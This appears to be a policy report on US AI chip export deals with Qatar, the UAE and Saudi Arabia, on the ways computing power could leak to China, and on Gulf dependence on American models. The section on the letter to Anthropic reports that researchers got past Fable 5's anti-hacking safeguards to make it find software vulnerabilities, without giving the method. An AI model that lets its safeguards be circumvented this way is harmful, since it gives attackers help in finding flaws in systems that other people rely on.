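The Commerce Department's deal with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026, is closer to the original American idea than either earlier deal, because it reserves two-thirds of its 300,000 chips for data centres that American companies operate. The other 100,000 are for QAI, the national company. That is nearly three times the number in Humain's licence, and at about 2.9 kilowatts a chip they would need 290 megawatts.

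The U.S. Department of Commerce says that the deal includes know-your-customer requirements and security requirements for physical and remote access, and that BIS will monitor compliance. It calls these requirements similar to those in "prior deals with other countries in the region". That description fits the November 2025 licences, but the July rule for the UAE has no such requirements. The announcement does not mention Chinese suppliers, although Huawei and other Chinese companies have also worked in Qatar.

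The Qatari announcement and BIS's rule on remote access came four days apart, so the announcement is good evidence of current American thinking about Gulf buyers. Officials chose a ceiling, a split and continuing supervision. They did not give Qatar the same status as the UAE, although Qatar had promised investment as part of an economic partnership that the department values at $1.2 trillion. The two governments also signed an AI partnership that would "encourage reciprocal investments", but the Qatari account in Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* gives no sums or timetable.

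Other Gulf states are less prominent chip buyers. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund invests heavily in data infrastructure abroad, while Kuwaiti AI ventures have struggled at home, according to Just Security. Bahrain matters mainly because it hosts Amazon data centres that Iran has attacked. BIS's control on Chinese remote access still applies to data centres worldwide, according to National Law Review, so a Kuwaiti or Bahraini operator with advanced American chips is already subject to at least that condition.

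### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has two programmes that could make such deals routine. Trump created the first, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose a "full-stack" package, from chips to applications, name the countries they want to sell to, and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and selected groups can seek federal support such as loans and guarantees.

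The order counters Chinese suppliers by offering foreign customers a complete American substitute. It requires the American groups to obey export controls but does not require a foreign customer to remove Huawei equipment from its other systems. A Saudi ministry could buy the full American package for its hospitals and keep Huawei Cloud for its schools. The policy would still make it harder for Huawei to sell, since a customer that already has American storage, networks and software has less reason to add Chinese products.

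No Gulf chip sale is publicly known to have gone through the programme by early December 2026. The Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42, Humain and Qatar without mentioning the programme. One reason may be that the Gulf's big buyers do not need what it offers. They have their own money and had already chosen American suppliers, but they needed permission to import the chips. Federal loans would matter more to a country such as Egypt, where the State Department has assembled an American offer to compete with Huawei's.

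### Pax Silica

The State Department runs the second programme, Pax Silica, which Jacob Helberg launched in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The UAE and Qatar joined the following month. The department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure a country, and denied that it meant to isolate anyone (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

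Its main product so far is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026. The signatories agreed on a common description of the technology and infrastructure that AI supply chains need, and promised to work together against theft and smuggling. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes a passage about acquisition by "hostile actors" that would give them a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". A government could cite that passage to justify removing Huawei, or could keep Huawei by arguing that it is not a hostile actor. Beijing still took the declaration as aimed at China, and a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China opposed closed and exclusive groups.

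The declaration proposes five working groups, including ones on supply-chain cooperation and security hubs, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how the partners will finance them. At Abu Dhabi prices, $250 million would pay for only about 8 megawatts of data centre. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

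Countries can get chips without joining Pax Silica, and joining does not guarantee good terms. Saudi Arabia had its licence before the coalition existed and did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Qatar signed and received its chip deal eight days later, on tighter terms than the UAE's. Pax Silica could still provide a common vendor rule, because its members have accepted that some suppliers are dangerous, but they have not yet agreed on which ones.

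### A standard contract or a separate bargain

The Middle East Institute argues for standard, published terms and a delivery timetable, so that other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could connect to the American AI stack through a repeatable arrangement. Published terms would also help outsiders, who currently cannot tell whether Humain had to promise more than G42 in November 2025, or whether QAI has promised more than both.

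Bargaining separately lets officials ask for what each buyer can give. Abu Dhabi could offer to sell control of G42, and Humain could promise never to start working with Huawei. Saudi Arabia would find a national ban on Huawei Cloud much harder, so a standard clause that every partner would accept might have to leave out such a ban. Separate deals also let the United States trade chips for investment or military help, which the Commerce Department seems to value. The department has considered making investment a routine condition. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a proposal under which orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get quick approval and buyers of large quantities would have to invest in American AI infrastructure. All the Gulf deals would be far above the lowest tier, whose largest orders would need only about 3 megawatts.

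Separate bargains cause trouble because buyers compare them. According to Just Security, Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will probably ask for the same arrangement as the UAE. According to The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, the UAE may now be able to buy American arms more easily than Saudi Arabia and, in some cases, Israel, and Washington may have to make further concessions.

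Israel has since gained a concrete reason to complain. BIS's November rule restricts factories from handing over finished advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight, designers based outside groups A:1 and A:5 and Taiwan cannot qualify as "authorised", so Israeli companies without individual approval are shut out. Taken literally, that test would favour a chip designer in Abu Dhabi, where there are few, over one in Tel Aviv. Israel does have prospects as a buyer of chips. Nvidia said its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its processors there by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

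If the United States responds to this pressure by copying the July rule, each new partner will get licence-free access without published security terms, an operator condition or a limit on numbers. Those terms would be standard but poor. Qatar's deal is a better model because it at least sets a ceiling, reserves a share for American operators and keeps BIS involved.

A sensible arrangement would set the same security terms for every country and leave volumes, investment and delivery dates to negotiation, since these depend on each country's electricity and money. The rules on customer checks, administrator accounts, forbidden equipment and outside inspection could be identical and public, because the risk that a disguised Chinese customer rents a server is much the same in Doha as in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia could then ask for as many chips as the UAE without reopening the security terms, and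 an American official could grant the request without explaining why one ally must meet a stricter test than another. The UAE would be the hardest country to bring into such a system, because it would have to accept conditions that no longer apply to it. The obvious time to ask it to do so is April 2027, when G42's approval expires.

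## Checking whether computing power leaks to China

American officials justify most of the conditions on Gulf buyers as a way to keep computing power from reaching China. It could get there in five ways, only one of which involves moving chips out of the data center.

| Path | What China gets | Main condition against it | Would counting the chips reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The chips | Licences and the list of approved buyers | Yes |
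| Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Chips outside China under Chinese control | Licence requirement based on the buyer's parent | Only if inspectors know who owns the buyer |
| Remote rental | Time on the chips | Customer checks and BIS's November 2026 rule | No |
| Theft of model weights | A trained model | Security at the site | No |
| Transfer of know-how | Software and skills | Exclusion of Chinese partners, staff screening | No |

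There seems to be no public case of G42's or Humain's chips serving a Chinese user against the rules. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a violation.

### Diverted chips

Many smugglers set up shell companies outside China so that sellers will accept them as buyers, and some have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. The UAE would suit them as a route because it re-exports goods worldwide. BIS acknowledged the risk in the Federal Register in July 2026, saying that it works with Emirati authorities to stop illicit networks from exploiting the country's new status and its transport links.

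The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the combined performance of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. Epoch is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, since each chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. For the supply-side estimate, it collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the China-side estimate, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the likely sales of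 each. Epoch ran both calculations many times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The median was 530,000 for the supply side and 700,000 for the China side, and the final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the supply side.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. A narrower range would be hard to defend because so little is known about undetected cases.

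Court records are better evidence, though they cover less. A Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to exporting and trying to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That sum would buy about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, the price that some of Epoch's other cases imply. Epoch counts only 1,776, the number that prosecutors believe reached China.

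Epoch ties no part of its estimate to the Gulf. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the supply-end total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. But the estimate stops at the end of 2025, when deliveries to Humain had only just begun and nobody had confirmed any to G42, so any leak from those chips would be too recent to be included.

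Megaspeed is the closest parallel to a Gulf operator because it has real data centres, which make a large order look normal. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. A single visit is also weak evidence against smuggling. In another case in the database, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send people to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

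David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued in June 2025 that people exaggerate the danger of smuggling. He said the chips come in server racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so it is easy to check that they are where they should be. This is mostly right for a known site that inspectors can enter. If thieves took 1 per cent of G42's 35,000 licensed chips, about five racks would be missing, and somebody who counted every rack would almost certainly notice.

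The argument is weaker for small thefts and for chips that never reach a data centre. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. A single rack of 72 chips could have supplied them all. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say most of the servers went from the front company to brokers and on to China. An inspector would therefore have had to visit the front company to learn that it could not have housed them. American officials would also have to send somebody to count the chips, which BIS did not require in its July rule.

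The incentive to smuggle will probably remain strong. In December 2026 Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling China its H200, the most advanced chip that American officials would let it ship there.

### Chips bought by a Chinese company abroad

A Chinese company can get chips without smuggling them by having a foreign subsidiary buy them. The licence requirement of November 2023, which depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, is meant to prevent this.

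In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part of the requirement covering the most powerful chips into the same paragraph as the rule's new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, it became unclear whether the older one still applied. BIS did not say until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had been enforcing the older requirement all along. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that this also applied to servers containing the chips.

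Some Chinese companies may have taken advantage of the confusion. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences. Nobody has published a count of any such purchases. BIS also said in the guidance that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase, so a subsidiary that obtained chips during that year may have grounds to keep using them.

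This path is harder to use in the UAE, where a Chinese subsidiary would not be on the list of approved buyers and would need a licence even without the test for Chinese parents. A more likely problem is a company with mixed ownership, such as an Abu Dhabi start-up owned 40 per cent by a Chinese fund and 60 per cent by an Emirati family. Its ultimate parent would be Emirati, so the November 2023 requirement probably would not apply, and BIS now presumes it will approve chip licences for the UAE. The fund that BlueFive Capital and China International Capital Corporation have planned for Chinese companies entering the Middle East could produce many such borderline cases.

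In this case, an inspector needs to see the shareholder register and the loan agreements and ask who can appoint the directors. Counting racks would only confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

### Renting the chips from a distance

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents from a data centre abroad, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. This can happen even if no chips leave the data centre and no Chinese visitors enter it.

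For years, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad mostly legally, because BIS did not count such rentals as exports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese companies renting capacity abroad, including in Southeast Asia. Epoch left these rentals out of its smuggling estimate because, as of April 2026, American rules generally allowed them. Evidence about them is thin because prosecutors do not bring cases about legal business.

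BIS's policy statement of 13 May 2025, on data centres that train models for Chinese companies, applied only if the exporter knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not cover ordinary commercial training or the routine use of trained models. The May 2026 guidance covered deliveries of chips to Chinese companies but not renting computing power to them.

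BIS closed much of the gap in November 2026 with its rule on remote access, which set a threshold of about 760 H100s. It decides applications to exceed the threshold case by case. The permitted rental is still significant. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would perform about 10^25 calculations in a year, and EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than that poses systemic risk.

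A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its capacity between buildings that work as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which share workloads over a network. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

BIS has also extended the control to some non-Chinese customers. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a renter that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An Abu Dhabi software company that builds a model on G42's servers and sells it to a bank in Shanghai might count towards the limit. G42 would have to ask not only who its customers are but also what they sell and to whom.

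BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. A Chinese company could in principle rent any amount of Emirati computing power for this, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. To enforce that limit, officials would have to know what the chips were doing, and nobody has fully worked out how to monitor that.

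Data centres that already sell Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. If BIS received several applications from the Gulf, it would know that Chinese companies had been renting there on a large scale. If it received none, either such customers are rare or the operators have not recognised them.

The Emirati government has its own reason to enforce the rule. In the November text, BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and a downgrade of their export status. The UAE had gained its better export status only four months earlier.

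### Whether Congress must act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubts about BIS's legal authority by giving it power over remote access to controlled goods, including licensing it and punishing violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, had moved to suspend the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

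The Senate has not passed the House bill or its own matching version, S. 3519, which FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed in June. Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the House bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee.

Its best chance of passing this year was as part of the annual defence bill, but Eastland does not name it among the three chip measures that Tim Scott cleared for that bill, one of which is the Chip Security Act. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

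For now the limit on Chinese renters depends on a regulation that BIS could withdraw and a court could narrow. A Gulf contract could protect against both by including the limit as a term.

### Did the July rule let Chinese renters in?

Just Security argued in July 2026 that the new UAE rule removed the limits on China's remote access to Emirati data centres, because officials had imposed those limits through licences that the listed companies no longer needed. But the rule kept listed companies subject to Part 744 of the EAR, which covers dangerous uses and users.

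Just Security was mostly right for the first four months after the rule took effect, because Part 744 then contained little about renting. It would have barred G42 from supplying computing power for a Chinese weapons programme, but it probably would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting 3,000 chips to train a shopping assistant.

BIS later tried to narrow this gap by claiming that an older control had always covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". The control faced a further difficulty in the UAE. BIS's guidance of May 2026 shows that the Diffusion Rule had moved it from Part 744 to Part 742 for the most powerful chips. The July rule then waived the Part 742 requirement if the final recipient and every end user were on the approved list. It is unclear whether a remote renter counts as an end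 user, so a listed company could arguably have rented even a majority of its most powerful chips to Chinese customers without a licence.

That does not mean anyone did so. G42 says it screens its customers, and its contracts with Microsoft and OpenAI may contain stricter terms. The November control, which also binds listed companies, has since narrowed the July gap to the amount below the threshold and customers whom nobody recognises as Chinese.

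### A tenth of the chips for a year

Suppose G42 has all 35,000 GB300 chips it was licensed to buy, and rents 10 per cent of them for a year to a Singapore company secretly owned by a Chinese AI developer. Suppose also that thieves steal 1 per cent of the chips from an identical site and smuggle them to China.

Epoch's figures imply that a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Epoch gives no figure for the GB300, but the GB300's basic arithmetic speed is similar to the B200's, so the same conversion is reasonable.

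| | Concealed rental | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chips | 3,500 | 350 |
| H100-equivalents | 8,750 | 875 |
| Computing in one year, in H100-years | 8,750 | 875 |
| Computing in five years, in H100-years | 8,750 if the rental ends after one year | 4,375 |
| Chips missing at an inspection | None | 350 |

The rental gives the Chinese developer ten times as much computing in the first year as the thieves get from their stolen chips. The thieves keep their chips, but after five years they have received only half of what the renter got in one, and by then the chips are old. The thieves also need electricity, spare parts and a building in China, while G42 provides all of that to its tenant.

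Sacks's inspector would therefore find the smaller leak and miss the larger one.

Under the November rule, the renter would be using more than eleven times the amount that requires a licence. If it spread the chips among a dozen shell companies, each would use about 730 H100-equivalents, just below the threshold, but BIS counts the total that a site provides to such customers. However, BIS requires a licence only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese use, so G42 might not have broken the rule if it made careful checks and the front company fooled it.

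The front company would be easier to catch through its spending. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the year's rental would cost about $153 million. A little-known Singaporean company that spends that much on computing, with no visible product or investors, ought to attract attention. An investigator could ask where the money came from and compare the contract with G42's telemetry to see whether the customer was training a large model.

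The threshold also lets a site rent about 300 GB300s to openly Chinese customers without a licence, nearly as many as the 350 that the thieves took. Officials would treat the theft as a serious failure of the Gulf deal, while the rental would be ordinary business, a contrast that BIS probably did not intend.

A leak of 8,750 H100-equivalents from a single site is about 1.3 per cent of the 660,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers moved into China from every country up to the end of 2025. But the Abu Dhabi campus could eventually hold about 2.5 million B200-class chips, and a tenth of those would be 625,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Epoch's whole estimate. The customer checks at Stargate UAE therefore matter far more in the long run than they do now, and most of the people doing them will work for commercial operators with capacity to fill.

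### Stealing the finished model

Someone who copies a trained model's weights gets the benefit of the training run without needing the chips that performed it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send it out of the building in about 13 minutes.

Just Security thinks the July rule encourages American companies to run their best models in Abu Dhabi, which would give a hacker in another country or an employee with a valid password more to steal. It argues that theft may also become harder to prevent, because American officials now have less visibility into Gulf data centres and less legal authority over them. That is a reasonable inference, but Just Security gives no example of a theft from a Gulf site.

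Since BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, no published American rule has dealt specifically with model weights held in the UAE. Their protection comes from G42's security system, its American partners' precautions, and conditions in individual licences.

An operator can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. Chatbot users receive text, which takes up very little space, so a sudden outflow of hundreds of gigabytes would stand out. Theft is much harder to spot when a customer trains its own model, because the customer has a legitimate reason to download the result. Even if the operator detected the theft, nobody could recover the copy. American officials can hold back the next shipment of chips after a diversion, but that would not stop people from using a stolen model.

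### Know-how and the missile allegation

The most serious public allegation about G42 and China does not involve American AI chips. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* (2025) adds that, according to two of the Financial Times's sources, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed that the missiles' longer range would give Chinese fighter pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

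G42 denied the allegation and accused the newspaper's sources of "questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

The evidence is serious but incomplete. Several unnamed people described classified intelligence to a newspaper, but nobody has published the intelligence itself. American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military, and it is unclear exactly what the technology was. Some retellings state the claims with more certainty. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, acknowledges that the intelligence only suggested a transfer but then states as a fact that the technology improved Chinese missiles.

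The UAE may not have broken any law. American export rules may not have applied to the software if G42 wrote it in-house without controlled American technology. G42's later promise to remove Huawei servers would not have prevented the transfer, because that promise concerned what G42 bought. Its 2024 policy of doing no business with anyone on the American government's list of restricted parties comes closer to preventing such a transfer, since Huawei is on the list and the policy covers selling as well as buying. But G42 could still supply an unlisted Chinese company, which could pass the software on.

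The reported transfer happened before Peng Xiao announced G42's break with China in 2023, so it is not evidence that G42 has broken its promises. It does explain why the Biden administration wanted those promises. The Week reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told senior Emirati officials that it was a case of "one strike and you're out". The Trump administration evidently did not treat the intelligence as disqualifying, as it approved 35,000 chips for G42 less than four weeks after the Financial Times report.

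American officials have another reason to want more than a verbal assurance from Abu Dhabi. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt construction of a Chinese port project near the city because it suspected the project had a military purpose. Leaked American intelligence suggested in 2023 that the work was continuing, as Middle East Eye recounts.

An engineer who learns to run a large Nvidia cluster can also pass that know-how to a Chinese partner in conversation, and screening at the time of hiring will not reveal what is said two years later. Opportunities for such contact remain because another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies took over G42's former China fund. A useful contract term would require G42 to record every transfer of software or technical data to a company with Chinese owners, whether or not that company is on an American list, and to let an outside auditor check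 the records against emails and invoices. This would catch formal exchanges but not private conversations.

American agencies would probably learn of a serious transfer through their own intelligence, as they say they did in 2022, but the public did not hear about that case for three years. If something similar happened in 2026, BIS might know before deciding on G42's renewal in April 2027, but Congress and G42's American customers might not.

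## Checking who depends on whom

If American officials caught G42 passing chips or know-how to China, their main response would be to cut G42 off. That threat works because Abu Dhabi buys nearly every part of its AI services from American companies. But those companies increasingly rely on the UAE for land, electricity and some of their money, and their servers there are within range of Iranian missiles.

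### Who can cut off what

| What could stop | Who could stop it | How fast | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | BIS | The same day, by letter to the exporter | Keep using installed chips, or buy from Huawei |
| Spare parts | American suppliers or BIS | Days to stop deliveries, years to feel the full effect | Stockpile parts, or strip some servers to repair others |
| Cloud accounts | The American operator or cloud company | Minutes | Seize the servers and install other software |
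| American AI models | The developer, by choice or on government orders | Hours | Switch to an open model |
| Permission to buy without a licence | BIS, by doing nothing | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | Apply for licences |
| Electricity and access to buildings | The UAE | Minutes | Move the work to another country |
| Emirati investment | Abu Dhabi's funds | Months | Find other investors |

Chips that have already arrived would keep working, because no published American rule requires a remote shutdown switch. They would wear out slowly. If 5 per cent of G42's 35,000 licensed chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have about 27,000 working chips after five years, though they would be old by then.

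Buying chips best protects a Gulf company against a halt in chip supplies, which takes effect slowly. It gives hardly any protection against losing access to accounts or models, which can happen much sooner.

The UAE's reliance on foreign AI engineers is a further weakness, because they can leave at any time and a war gives them a reason to. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 per cent in Israel.

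### The letter to Anthropic

A model can become unavailable quickly, as a case from June 2026 shows. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5, the public version, had strict safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

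On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about two of its models. It needed a licence before supplying either one "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

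The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the Commerce Department saw a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities.

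The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day with an extra filter against the reported technique. Foreign members of the Mythos programme had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

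A company in Abu Dhabi with thousands of Nvidia chips would have lost Fable 5 on the same evening as a company in Paris with none. Neither could have avoided the order by running the model locally, because the order also covered transfers within a country. If G42 had held a copy on its own servers, it might have been physically able to keep using the model, but it would have received no updates and put its chip supply at risk.

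The approved list would not have helped either, even if BIS had added the UAE to it by June. The letter used Part 744 of the export regulations, according to the Harvard Law Review, and the list does not override that part. A similar letter today would therefore bind the companies that supply G42.

Officials can write such letters quickly. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the one to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global reports. The letter's legal basis is as doubtful as that of the November rule on remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised that such access was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but a lawsuit takes months, and customers have to do without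 the model in the meantime.

The Gulf had no part in the dispute, and the episode was not an attempt to put pressure on it. Even so, good relations with Washington would not have prevented a Gulf buyer's loss. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that customers usually had no contractual remedy, and that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

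Abu Dhabi has since taken on more of this risk through Adnoc's agreement with OpenAI. According to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adnoc will coordinate production and sales on an OpenAI platform, and expects some plans that used to take months to take hours. Its own experts will keep control of the main decisions, and it has an in-house AI system, ENERGYai, trained on its records. If OpenAI had to withdraw its models next year, Adnoc could presumably go back to its old methods, but after five years the people who knew those methods might have left.

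Adnoc could ask OpenAI for advance notice of a withdrawal, or for the right to keep an older model while it finds a replacement. But OpenAI cannot promise to disobey its government, so a useful guarantee would have to come from Washington. It could, for example, give approved Gulf customers 30 days to switch after an order aimed at a safety flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, but officials who believe a model is dangerous will want it shut off at once.

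Access may also slow without any such order. Anthropic has promised to let the government test its most capable models before release. Mayer Brown reports that another American developer, at the government's request, gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. If this becomes normal, a Gulf ministry may get each new model weeks after an American bank does.

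### How much autonomy the Gulf can buy

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf is gaining independence despite all this. He told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is "a spectrum of growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep", and that open models, abundant energy and disciplined investment are moving the Gulf along it. He also argues that the region gains by making itself integral to America's worldwide computing network.

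Open models are the strongest part of this argument. Nobody can withdraw a model after a company has downloaded it, and the Gulf has the chips to run one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about ten GB300 chips, so even a tenth of G42's 35,000 could hold hundreds of copies. Chips therefore do secure something, because an open model can't run without them.

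The replacement would be weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes in which Kimi K3 broke into a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Newer open models have probably narrowed that gap, and an oil company rarely needs that ability. A slightly weaker model would do for many ordinary tasks. The larger worry is that most of the best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next ones.

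Energy gives the Gulf less independence than Soliman suggests. Electricity cannot replace a withdrawn model, and it gives the UAE leverage over American companies only if they cannot get it elsewhere. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about the same in the UAE and the United States, and that energy was cheaper in the United States. The estimate did not account for the UAE's real advantage, which is that large sites wait less time for a grid connection.

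Gulf stakes in American AI companies are harder to judge because their exact sizes are not public. MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have both invested in Anthropic. EnterpriseAM notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, no Gulf investor held the 5 per cent that would have required the company to name it. Existing investors expect Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion, and 5 per cent of that is $75 billion. A Gulf fund could therefore own tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares and still be a small shareholder.

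MGX helped lead a funding round for Anthropic four months before Lutnick's letter, but the investment made no difference because a shareholder cannot overrule a government order. A stake gives its holder a share of the profits and perhaps access to the chief executive.

Core42's data centre in New York is beyond the reach of Iranian missiles, but an American court could quickly freeze it. MGX's project near Paris is better protected from the US government and probably does more for Emirati independence than a larger site in New York would, even if it earns less.

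The Gulf also gives up some safety when it runs its own systems. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a company like Amazon can move customers' work to another country after an attack. A government that runs banking or public services on its own servers cannot easily do the same. One solution is a "digital embassy", a set of servers abroad that remains under the owner's laws. Estonia keeps copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's consent. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet, and Marks calls it "a big ask" for a host country to accept servers whose contents it cannot see.

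In the longer term, the United States risks encouraging people to build substitutes by cutting them off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe later built its own system, Galileo, although most of the countries involved were American allies. The comparison only partly fits the Gulf, because Europe could build satellites, whereas neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia can make advanced chips or is likely to soon. They can keep more than one supplier, which is cheaper than making chips, and Humain already does this by running a Chinese open model on American chips.

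### What ties American companies to the Gulf

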